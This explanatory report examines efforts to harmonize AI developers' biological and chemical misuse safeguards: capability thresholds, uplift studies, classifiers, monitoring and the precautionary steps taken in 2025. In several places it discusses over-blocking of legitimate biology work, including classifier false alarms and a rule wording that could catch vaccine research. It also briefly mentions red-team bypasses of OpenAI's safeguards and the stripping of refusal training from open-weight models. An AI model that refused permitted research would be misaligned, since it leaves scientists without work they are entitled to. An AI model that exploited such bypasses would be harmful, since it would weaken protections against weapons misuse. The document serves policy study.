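# Harmonizing biological misuse safeguards across AI developers and regulators

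## What are biological misuse safeguards, and what would harmonizing them mean?

Biological misuse safeguards are measures that make it harder to use an artificial intelligence (AI) model to produce a biological or chemical weapon. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, restrict who may use the most capable versions, and monitor accounts for signs of abuse. Leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each decide how dangerous a model must be before stronger safeguards apply, and what those safeguards are. Governments have begun to add their own rules. Harmonization is the attempt to make all these rules consistent, and can range from agreeing on a few terms to letting a regulator penalize companies that don't comply.

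### Dual use and uplift

Someone designing a vaccine needs to know how a virus behaves, which changes help it escape the immune system and why an experiment failed. Biologists call this knowledge dual-use because someone trying to make a virus more harmful needs much of it too. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information behind a bioweapon "is also used to create an antidote or a vaccine".

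*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how researchers used protein language models during the Covid-19 pandemic. These AI models learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. Researchers used them to predict which variants of the virus would thrive and evade immunity, which sped up work on vaccines and treatments. The same kind of prediction could in principle guide someone who wanted to cause harm. Ordinary chatbots raise the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in national plans for responding to a biological attack. A public health student and an attacker might ask that question in identical words.

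Information alone is not enough to make a biological weapon. Making one also takes equipment, materials and practical laboratory skill, which some experts think remain serious obstacles for a beginner. The useful measure of an AI model is therefore its uplift, meaning how much more successful a person is at a task with the model than the same person would be without it.

An uplift study compares two groups of volunteers on the same task, because a person who repeated the task would remember it from the first attempt. One group gets the model and the other gets, say, only a web browser. If 20 in 100 people finish the task with the browser and 32 in 100 finish it with the model, the uplift is 12 percentage points, or a success rate 1.6 times as high. The task is nearly always a harmless stand-in, such as growing low-risk bacteria, because a study of real weapons work could break national security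 laws or the treaties that ban these weapons. Results so far range from no significant effect on laboratory work to several-fold gains on tasks done at a computer.

Uplift depends on who the user is. Chan and colleagues expect a lone actor to gain mainly information and troubleshooting help, and a well-resourced state programme to gain less in relative terms because it starts from a higher base. A high score on a knowledge test is also not the same as uplift. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, the leading model answered 43.8% of questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists working within their own specialties, but this does not show that a novice with that model could complete an experiment.

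### Four kinds of safeguard

Some safeguards are built into the model. A developer can remove hazardous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it, or train the finished model to decline dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a catalogue from an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes the weakness of each. Filtering data thoroughly enough to remove the danger can also remove knowledge that vaccine research needs. Refusal training changes a model's behavior but not its underlying ability, so it is less effective once outsiders can retrain the model.

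Classifiers are separate models that check requests and answers during use and flag or block hazardous ones. They slow the service a little and produce false alarms, which affect working biologists most. Developers can also send requests to a different model instead of blocking them. As of September 2026, Anthropic's leading model, Fable, handed most biology and chemistry requests to an older model that the company considered safer in those fields.

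Safeguards also control who can use a model. All three companies named above run trusted-access programmes, which vet users before giving them advanced capabilities. This vetting is part of a wider choice about the release condition, meaning how the developer makes the model available, which matters a great deal for harmonization. A developer can keep a model for internal use, limit it to vetted users, offer it as a public service, or release it as an open-weight model, whose weights (learned parameters) anyone can download, run and alter.

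A simple formula shows why the release condition matters. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the expected harm from each route to an attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from a success. Subtracting the harm expected without AI gives the part that AI adds. They then multiply by a factor for the release condition. A public service counts as 1 and vetted access as less than 1. Downloadable weights can exceed 1, since users can copy the model, retrain it and strip out its protections. The particular values that Anterola and colleagues use are their own assumptions, not measurements, but the structure makes the point well enough: one model can carry quite different risks depending on who can reach it and in what form.

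The last safeguard is monitoring, in which a developer looks across weeks of use for patterns that no single request would reveal, such as an account that keeps probing the same sensitive subject. The developer can then investigate or close the account. It is hard to do this without invading privacy or accusing ordinary researchers. Developers also cannot monitor what people do with model weights they have downloaded to their own machines.

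None of these measures is reliable alone, so developers combine several, and the Forum advises choosing ones that fail independently.

### How test results lead to safeguards

A developer links testing to safeguards through its frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish such frameworks. Most frameworks centre on an if-then commitment to apply certain protections if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, called the capability threshold.

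Two thresholds recur across companies, though the exact wording varies. A model reaches the lower biological threshold if it can significantly help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, and the upper biological threshold if it can significantly help experts make novel and far more dangerous ones.

A developer could instead base its threshold on the amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. It could also use a stated probability of disaster, which is the actual concern but which no one can estimate with much confidence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) presents capability thresholds as the workable compromise between the two.

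A developer typically tests a new model with question sets, has specialists try to draw out dangerous help, and sometimes runs an uplift study. No single test is conclusive, so staff weigh the results together to decide whether the model has reached the threshold, or at least whether they can rule that out. If they cannot rule it out, they may add safeguards as a precaution, as several companies did in 2025. They then judge whether the remaining risk is low enough for the planned release. These decisions involve a good deal of judgement, mostly the developer's own.

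### Five things that can be harmonized

People who call for harmonized safeguards can mean very different things, and it helps to separate them.

| Level | What the parties agree on |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What words such as "uplift" and "novice" mean |
| Capability thresholds | How much help is too much |
| Measurement | Which tests, against which comparison, show that a model gives that much help |
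| Minimum safeguards | What a developer must do once a model reaches the threshold |
| Enforcement | Who checks, and what happens to a developer that falls short |

Suppose two hypothetical developers, Aster and Birch, have both published a promise to strengthen safeguards once a model gives "significant help to people with basic training". Their newest models are equally capable, and in the trial described earlier each would raise the success rate from 20 in 100 to 32 in 100. Although the promises use the same words, the developers interpret "significant" differently. Aster counts a gain of 10 percentage points as significant, so its model has crossed the line. Birch requires the success rate to double, so its model has not.

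Even if Birch adopts the 10-point trigger, it can still choose a different comparison from Aster's. Aster compares its model with a web browser. Birch argues that people already have other AI models, finds that 26 in 100 of them finish the task without its new model, and reports a gain of only 6 points. If the two companies agree on one comparison and both models cross the trigger, Aster may respond with classifiers and identity checks while Birch adds some refusal training, and each can truthfully claim to have strengthened its safeguards. Even a signed list of minimum safeguards would not stop Birch from switching on its classifiers two months late to meet a launch date, unless someone outside the company has the right to inspect its safeguards and the power to act on what they find.

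In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum found that its members' frameworks had converged on one core concern, help to non-experts, but described the help that mattered as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" without fixing an amount. Some companies measured that help against the resources available in a fixed year, and others against whatever was publicly available at the time of testing. Using a fixed year prevents the baseline from rising and hiding a growing danger, though it looks more artificial as time passes. A year later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, judged that "meaningful uplift" names the right concern but still lacks the numbers that consistent enforcement would need.

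Something close to the Aster and Birch case has already happened in cybersecurity. Anterola and colleagues compare two models from April 2026 on the same simulated attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 2 runs in 10, and OpenAI's framework put it in a category that required stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed 6 in 10, but Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold, so the result triggered nothing in it. (This concerns the framework only. A company can always take precautions that its policy does not demand.)

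### A common floor is not a single rulebook

Anterola and colleagues use "harmonization" to mean a common floor, which is a minimum standard with a shared way of measuring it. Each company may be stricter than the floor. If the floor required companies to act at a gain of 10 points, Aster could still act at 5. Identical rules would remove that freedom and tie every company to one choice of safeguards, even if a better one came along. A floor can also vary with release conditions, with light requirements for a model that stays inside the company and much stricter ones for a model that anybody can download.

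If one company adopts a weak trigger, its competitors come under pressure to match it, and a floor limits how far down that can go. Another reason for a floor is that a user blocked by one provider may turn to another. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its framework would reduce the risk to society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Deciding where to set the floor is harder. When Anterola and colleagues tried to calculate one for biology, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a number.

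Any such arrangement would involve at least five groups:

- Developers build the models, run most of the tests and write the frontier safety frameworks.
- Intermediaries, such as cloud platforms, resellers and application makers, offer another developer's model to users.
- DNA suppliers make synthetic genetic material to order, the step at which a design on a screen becomes a physical molecule, and can check both the order and the customer first.
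- Governments can turn voluntary promises into legal duties, as the European Union and California have started to do.
- Evaluators test models from outside the company. One of them, in SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, asks policymakers to build systems that can tell marginal assistance from dangerous uplift before a model release forces the decision.

Harmonization has support from both researchers and industry. Anterola and colleagues want minimum thresholds that outsiders can audit, and the industry's Frontier Model Forum has suggested that companies agree on what "significant" uplift means. There are doubts about whether anyone can yet say where to set a shared threshold. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, told reporters that there was no scientific consensus (The Irish Times) on how much risk AI poses in biology, and Bengio and colleagues observe that the level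 of risk people accept may differ between regions.

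## Where do AI developers draw the line on biological and chemical help?

Developers draw this line in their frontier safety frameworks and their usage policies. The frameworks set capability thresholds, which apply to a whole model and determine how well the company must protect it. The usage policies determine what customers may do with the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind word their lower biological thresholds in much the same way, though the details leave room for different decisions. Their upper thresholds have much less in common. Anthropic rewrote its upper threshold in May 2026, after admitting that the old one, read literally, did not capture the danger the company had in mind.

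### The thresholds side by side

The Anthropic rows below are based on the company's frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. The other rows are based on Anterola and colleagues, who quote OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework. They used version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since updated twice.

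| Threshold | Who gets the help | Type of weapon | Compared with | Safeguards triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower (CB-1) | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Chemical or biological, with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Not stated | Classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, continual testing for weaknesses, security controls |
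| OpenAI, lower (High) | Novices | Known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | Stronger safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, lower (CBRN uplift level 1) | Actors with low to medium resources | CBRN weapons, where the help adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Not stated | Stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic, upper (CB-2) | A well-resourced team | Novel chemical or biological, with consequences like those of Covid-19 or worse | The best AI models of 2023 | The lower threshold's protections across more uses, plus advice to policymakers |
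| OpenAI, upper (Critical) | An expert, or nobody if the model can do the work alone | Highly dangerous and novel | Not stated | Stronger safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, upper | None published | | | |

### How close the lower thresholds are

All three companies worry about help for people who are not leading specialists. Anterola and colleagues therefore think a shared rule is more feasible at this lower threshold than at the upper one. They also warn that the companies agree only in their written policies, and would rather base a shared minimum standard on something measured. Their caution seems right, because the three policies differ in ways that could change a decision.

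Anthropic and OpenAI describe the skill of the person being helped, while Google DeepMind describes the person's resources. Anterola and colleagues take "low to medium resourced" to imply roughly the same level of expertise as the other two descriptions, but a small group with a moderate budget could include a trained microbiologist, and an undergraduate could have no money. A model useful only to the microbiologist might count under Google DeepMind's wording but would not count under the other two.

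The thresholds also differ in the size of the harm they cover. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both mention a large scale, whereas OpenAI's wording covers any known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may well have only large attacks in mind, but its wording sets no minimum, so read literally it would include a model that helped novices make a chemical weapon able to kill a handful of people. Anthropic's threshold also covers helping someone "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, while OpenAI's concerns only creating one. A model that was good at one stage and poor at the rest could therefore meet one company's threshold but not the other's.

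Google DeepMind's threshold depends partly on facts outside the model, such as how many people attempt a biological attack. If very few do, a model could help each of them a great deal and still add little expected harm. Anterola and colleagues make this point about cyberattacks, where a model could reach OpenAI's High category without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. The two companies' biological thresholds have the same structural difference.

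Of the three developers, only OpenAI sets a baseline year for its lower threshold. It uses 2021, before ChatGPT's public release, so nearly all the help that chatbots have added since then counts towards the threshold. Anthropic sets a baseline year only for its upper threshold.

The companies have reached different conclusions about their own models. In 2025, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as past the lower threshold, as a precaution, and kept that status for later models. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5, though it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. The published wording does not show whether Gemini 3 Pro was less helpful to an attacker or Google DeepMind's threshold is harder to reach.

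### Why Anthropic found its own wording hard to apply

Anthropic acknowledged this problem with the lower threshold in the system card it published with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, writing that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes". Anterola and colleagues quote the remark as evidence that the company considers the threshold under-specified.

The upper threshold then covered models that could "significantly help" actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support to produce weapons far more destructive than Covid-19. Anthropic acknowledged that, if this wording was taken at face value, "many models already" gave such teams significant help. An assistant that summarizes papers and fixes analysis code significantly helps almost any research team, including a malicious one. Anthropic said this very literal reading did not match the risks its policy was about,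 and it did not treat Opus 4.7 as having crossed the threshold. It said it would probably revise the text.

The revision came on 26 May 2026. In its version history, Anthropic gives the purpose as "to better track the threat model of concern". The current threshold applies when a model can functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. Anthropic spells out most of the terms in footnotes:

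- A well-resourced team is, for example, a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading international programmes.
- The specialists whom the model would replace are a small group worldwide, perhaps hundreds of people.
- The comparison is a world in which the team has only the best AI models of 2023.
- The weapon must have the potential for consequences comparable to those of Covid-19, or worse.

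This made the threshold harder to reach in one way and easier in another. A model must now do more, since replacing a world-leading specialist is much harder than significantly helping a team. But the weapon can be less extreme, because harm on the scale of Covid-19 is now enough, while the earlier text required harm far beyond that. The description of the attacker has also changed. When Anthropic added a threshold of this kind in March 2025, it was concerned with moderately resourced state programmes.

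The new text is better, if only because it no longer covers ordinary research assistance. The revision also shows that the old text was of little use to outsiders. A regulator could have argued from the literal words "significantly help" that a model had crossed the threshold, even though Anthropic considered it below.

Better definitions do not settle which evaluation results show that a model has crossed a threshold. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy named the evaluations that would indicate a crossing. Anthropic now writes that it cannot give highly specific detail in advance, so the decision appears in the documents that accompany each model. Shanghai AI Laboratory bases its framework's warning lines on benchmark scores. Outsiders can check a score more easily than a phrase such as "functionally substitute", but a score does not measure uplift.

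### Why the upper thresholds are further apart

A model reaches OpenAI's upper threshold if it can either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat or complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention. Anthropic's threshold has no equivalent to the second condition because it describes a human team using the model. A highly automated system with no special scientific insight might therefore reach OpenAI's threshold first. A model that gave brilliant advice but could not carry out the work itself might reach Anthropic's threshold, and whether it reached OpenAI's would depend on what "enable" means.

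Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI has not turned its Critical definition into a published test. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 presents the biological and chemical evaluations as a way to rule out Critical capability. This is sensible while models are clearly below the threshold, since a model that fails an easier task presumably can't do the harder one. It is less useful once a model starts to pass the easier tasks, because somebody then has to decide what would show that the model had reached Critical.

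Google DeepMind has only one CBRN threshold, so it has no upper one to compare. Anterola and colleagues concluded in July 2026 that harmonizing the upper thresholds would need much more information and better methods. That conclusion still holds under Anthropic's newer wording, which makes the company's threshold clearer but probably moves it further from OpenAI's.

### What a company promises once a model crosses

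In September 2023, Anthropic based its first policy on simple if-then commitments. For each threshold, the current version lists Anthropic's own plan in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another, and the two can differ substantially.

At the lower threshold, Anthropic's plans nearly match the industry recommendation. Anthropic plans to keep classifiers at least as robust as the first set it built for this purpose, though trusted users can get exemptions. It also pays outsiders who find weaknesses, tests its own defences and gathers intelligence on people who try to defeat them. The industry recommendation says a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using its products or by stealing its model's weights. Anthropic expects to meet that standard continuously,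 but offers no guarantee against attackers who adapt.

At the upper threshold, Anthropic's own plan differs from what it recommends for developers generally. It recommends that developers be able to resist even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers, which it thinks would probably require security close to SL4, the fourth of five levels defined by the research organization RAND for protecting model weights. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as those for the lower threshold to a wider set of uses, and to send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. Anthropic does not say here, as it does for the lower threshold, that it expects to meet the industry standard.

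Anthropic says it cannot commit unilaterally to its recommendations for the industry, because less careful rivals could set the pace of development if it stopped. This complicates harmonization, because anyone adopting Anthropic's upper threshold as a common minimum standard would have to choose between what the company plans to do and what it thinks all developers should do.

The table's entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are brief, but OpenAI's response to GPT-5.5's cyberattack results gives some idea of its practice. OpenAI introduced safeguards on the public service, started a trusted-access programme, and published the test results alongside the criteria it had set beforehand.

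### Chemistry mostly follows biology

None of the three companies has a separate threshold for chemistry. Anthropic and OpenAI pair chemical weapons with biological ones, and Google DeepMind groups both with radiological and nuclear weapons. But chemical and biological weapons carry different risks. A chemical agent does not reproduce or spread from person to person, so a chemical attack is unlikely to approach the toll of a pandemic.

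Anthropic's upper threshold is therefore mainly biological in practice, despite the word "chemical" in its title. The lower thresholds are different. A model with strong chemistry and weak biology could cross OpenAI's on chemistry alone, because the definition uses the words "biological or chemical". It is unclear from the wording whether biologists would then face the same restrictions as chemists. A common floor could set different triggers for the two fields, which would at least show which kind of ability had caused the concern.

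### Everyday answers

Most users encounter a developer's limits through its usage policy and the classifiers and refusals that enforce it, rather than through its capability thresholds. One example is Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which the company recently revised. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published in October, most of the changes clarify existing rules, and they draw partly on attempts at weapons development that the company had observed over the previous year. The new version took effect on 12 November.

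The policy restricts uses rather than whole subjects or industries, so a drug company or a chemistry student can use the service for ordinary work. A permitted request may still not get an answer from the best model, as Fable's rerouting of biology and chemistry requests shows.

Anthropic bans all users from working on the production, acquisition or deployment of biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, their precursors or their delivery mechanisms. It also bans changes to biological or chemical agents that "adjust or optimize" properties such as lethality, transmissibility or resistance to medical treatment. If Anthropic suspects a breach, it may warn the user, slow or limit their access, or close the account.

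The rule on altering agents could be read to cover some vaccine research, because some vaccines contain a weakened virus, and weakening a virus means adjusting how harmful it is. The rule appears under a heading about developing weapons, so Anthropic presumably does not mean to ban this research. Still, a classifier has to assess a request from its text, often without information about who sent it or why.

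To deal with this uncertainty, Anthropic tells users that a blocked answer does not by itself mean they broke the rules, and it lets eligible researchers apply for adjusted safeguards through its Life Sciences Verification Program. A legitimate scientist could therefore have a request blocked at first and the same request answered after approval. Certain government customers can also negotiate different restrictions if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate.

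Anthropic's cyber rules include a statement that they do not prohibit security research on systems the user owns or has permission to test, but its weapons rules contain no equivalent statement for defensive biology. One possible reason is that a company can authorize a test of its own network, whereas nobody can give permission on behalf of everyone a dangerous pathogen might reach. Biologists therefore have less written assurance than security researchers that legitimate work is allowed, and depend more on the verification programme.

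The weapons rules also don't specify how much detail an answer may contain. A general explanation of how a class of pathogen causes disease can concern the same subject as detailed help with an experiment, but the difference matters greatly for misuse. Developers have to draw that distinction through training and classifiers. Two companies could publish identical usage policies and still have models that answer differently, because only one had trained its model to stop at a general explanation.

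Usage policies are also much broader than thresholds. Anthropic's policy bans help with chemical weapons of any size, explosives and nuclear devices, whereas its two weapons thresholds concern chemical and biological catastrophes. A refusal therefore doesn't mean that a request came near a threshold. Even if developers agreed on every threshold in the table, a biologist who used two of their services might notice no change.

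### How outside reviewers compared the frameworks

Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI also have frontier safety frameworks. Reviewers have compared frameworks across the industry by counting or grading their contents.

Anterola and colleagues report totals from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, for twelve published policies in 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, eight gave conditions for halting development, and nine specified how often the company would test its models. All twelve had some mechanism for accountability. METR added that each policy was nonetheless "unique and reflects a distinct approach to AI risk management."

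These counts show that the basic design has spread widely, although a quarter of the policies lacked a capability threshold. They show little about how demanding the policies are, because a framework with a vague threshold counts the same as one with a precise threshold.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI tried to grade the contents of companies' safety frameworks. They based 65 weighted criteria on risk-management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored twelve companies on each criterion and supported the scores with quotations and reasons. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyzes and responds to risks, and who is responsible.

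Under one group of criteria especially relevant to biological thresholds, a company should state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity, and choose measurable signs that it is approaching that limit. It should pair each sign with a measurable target for its safeguards. In biology, the sign might be a result in an uplift study, and the target the share of hazardous requests that a classifier must catch. If the company cannot reach the target, it should pause.

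Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. No company scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues blame the use of subjective words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Google DeepMind's CBRN threshold, for example, includes the phrase "severe scale". Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for risks not yet identified.

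A score of 18% measures a company's written policy against a standard from industries with decades of experience, not how safe the company is. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement and records whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company's written policy may also not match its practice, as they note, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly. The ranking is also dated, since Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its framework in February 2026.

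A company that adopted the best practice found at any of the companies on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the best practices combined would score 75% and the median company scores 20%. In risk analysis the figures are 39% and 17%, which suggests that even the leaders have not worked out how to do it. Companies could therefore probably agree sooner on who makes a decision and who checks it than on how much biological risk is too much.

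Some of the governance gaps are quite basic. Only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to an executive risk officer. G42, Microsoft and Cohere mentioned something related with little explanation. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Several companies measured their risk against that of competitors. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including a pause in development, which would make it hard for an outsider to show that a company had broken its promise.

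Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. They want companies to publish a log of changes with reasons, so that readers can tell a reasonable correction from a retreat. Anthropic publishes such a log, along with marked-up copies of most recent versions. In its entry for the new upper biological threshold, Anthropic explains the change in a single clause but does not point out that one part of the test became harder to meet and another easier.

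## Why did several developers strengthen biological safeguards within months in 2025?

Between 22 May and 1 August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra biological safeguards. None had shown that its model had reached the lower biological threshold, but none could confidently rule this out. The best explanation for the timing is that their models had become similarly capable, though shared evaluators and months of preparation also contributed.

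| Date | Model | What the developer concluded about the lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Could not rule it out |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | No definitive evidence, but treated the model as High |
| 1 August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | Early-warning level reached, more study needed |
| August 2025 | GPT-5's reasoning version (OpenAI) | Same as for ChatGPT agent |
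| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Not reached |

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic decided to act before it had the test results. Its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold to need only baseline protections, but it had improved on tasks related to weapons work. After launching it, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025), the company resolved to give its next leading model stronger protections even if it had not established a need for them. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) was its name for the protections its policy then attached to the lower threshold. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) dates the announcement to 22 May.

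Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, or about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic's analysis put the acceptable limit at 2.8 times and significant additional risk at 5 times, so the model was slightly under the limit. But both averages had a margin of 13 percentage points either way. At the extremes of those margins, the ratio could be as low as 1.3, well under the limit, or as high as 6.3, above the level for significant additional risk.

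Other tests gave mixed results. The model scored 0.83 on one of two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 threshold that Anthropic treated as evidence for needing ASL-3, and 0.72 on the other, in a middle range that called for further evaluation. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and below the 27 that would have concerned Anthropic. All the participants in the planning trial also made critical errors.

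Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released alongside Opus 4, produced a ratio of 1.7 and stayed under the baseline protections.

For Opus 4, Anthropic added real-time classifiers that initially covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. The company also reviewed conversations afterwards, paid outsiders to report weaknesses, and offered exemptions to organizations it had vetted. It tightened security around the model's weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems.

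### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

OpenAI had also been preparing. It revised its framework in April (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025), and in June it forecast that upcoming models would reach the framework's High threshold (*Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, 2025). By then it had put early versions of its new safeguards on o3, a reasoning model that it still considered below that threshold. Fortune (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some of o3's successors to cross it.

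ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for a user, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology, though it was only a little better at biology than o3. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) includes a test by SecureBio, an outside evaluator, with ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. The two performed roughly equally on tasks where searching helped less.

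OpenAI argued for acting because its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of the High threshold, and a series of minor improvements could carry a model over it even if no single one looked important. That is reasonable, but it makes it somewhat arbitrary which release counts as crossing the threshold.

An OpenAI study found that ChatGPT agent gave novices no large benefit. People with science backgrounds outside biology took two quizzes on biological threats, one with search engines and other ordinary resources and one with ChatGPT agent available. Average scores were 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it on one set of questions, and 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it on the other. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, so the study could easily have missed a small one. Participants used a near-final version of the product, so the result reflects its safeguards as well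 as the model's ability.

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse weapons requests and to keep its answers general on dual-use topics. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checked whether each answer was safe to show. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model caught 84% of the hazardous content, but about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI accepted the false alarms to catch more hazardous content. It also banned abusive accounts and started building a trusted-access programme. Britain's AI Security Institute found seven general ways around early versions of the safeguards, all of which OpenAI says it fixed.

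Some of OpenAI's safeguards went beyond what its High threshold required. The threshold covers help to novices, but OpenAI also guarded against misuse by experts working with known threats because its outside advisers were worried about that too.

Outsiders could not check every safeguard. *ChatGPT Agent*, a forum post, complained that OpenAI had not said whether it had the security controls its framework required for a High model, and added that a claim to have them would be nearly impossible for outsiders to disprove.

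In August, OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning version the same way, again without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and the weaker case of xAI

Google DeepMind adds an alert threshold, which a model should reach before it reaches the capability threshold itself. In its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the company concluded that the model knew enough about some stages of some CBRN scenarios to reach the alert threshold. Deep Think outscored earlier Gemini models on all the external biology and chemistry question sets the company used. It also gave more detailed answers, some of them potentially usable.

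Google DeepMind said it needed more detailed study to decide whether the model had reached the capability threshold. In the meantime, it added measures to block dangerous answers, monitored use at several levels, restricted abusive accounts and tested whether these defences worked. It had already met the security level its framework required for this threshold.

The evidence on xAI is thinner. Its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, describes refusal training, a fixed reminder of the company's safety policy and "input filters to safeguard against abuse". xAI was therefore filtering requests by then, but "abuse" could mean many things, and the description does not connect the filters to a biological test result. This makes xAI a poor guide to why the other three developers acted when they did.

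### Why "precautionary" matters

In the summer of 2025, three companies found that their tests could no longer rule out that their products could help amateurs make weapons. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, Fortune (2025) reported that the model's High classification meant it could meaningfully assist novices, but OpenAI had said only that it was taking precautions without definitive evidence of this.

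Doubt was therefore enough to trigger the safeguards. Anthropic's written policy required stronger protections unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. By November, Google DeepMind had a similar rule for cases when it could not rule out that a model had reached its threshold. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, praised OpenAI's decision as an example for other developers.

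This is a sensible way to handle a risk that nobody can measure well, since proof might come only from an attack, but it makes harmonization harder. If two companies share a threshold and have equally capable models, the one with weaker tests, or with a stricter standard for ruling out that its model has crossed the threshold, will add safeguards sooner. A company that barely tests might never find a reason for doubt. A common floor would have to specify both the threshold and how much evidence a company needs to declare a model below it.

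Precautionary safeguards are also easier to withdraw. Anthropic said at the time that it might remove the ASL-3 protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

### Why it happened at the same time

The best-supported explanation is that several developers' models reached similar capabilities at about the same time. All three companies justified their decisions by comparing the new model with their own earlier ones, and outside testing found the same pattern across more developers. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 models from seven other developers. It could not rule out that most of them belonged in the zone where the lab recommends stronger safeguards against biological and chemical misuse, but it cautioned that firmer claims would need more detailed work.

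If high scores alone had been enough to prompt stronger safeguards, companies would have acted earlier. Some of the models the Shanghai researchers tested dated from 2024, and OpenAI found that even its older GPT-4o scored above the average human expert on a set of virology questions. Preparation explains more of the timing. Anthropic had chosen Opus 4 for stronger protections before it knew the results, and OpenAI tried out its safeguards on o3 first. Once safeguards are ready, a company can more easily declare that a model might be dangerous, because the declaration no longer delays the launch.

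The companies also relied on many of the same evaluators. SecureBio's virology questions appear in all three companies' tests, and Anthropic notes that major developers share them through the Frontier Model Forum. This probably contributed to the companies' shared concerns, but results on these questions did not determine their decisions to strengthen safeguards. Anthropic considered the questions too easy to be informative by then, since even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the experts, and ChatGPT agent did no better on them than OpenAI's earlier models. The companies relied more on their own evidence, such as Anthropic's planning trial and Google DeepMind's expert questioning.

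Industry discussion seems to have influenced the design of the safeguards more than their timing. Anthropic consulted biosecurity experts at a meeting the Forum organized. Anthropic and OpenAI both concluded that an attacker would need a model's help repeatedly over a long period, and both focused on preventing any single technique from reliably defeating all their safeguards. There is no sign that the companies agreed on dates, and in June OpenAI was still warning that "not all organizations will take the same precautions".

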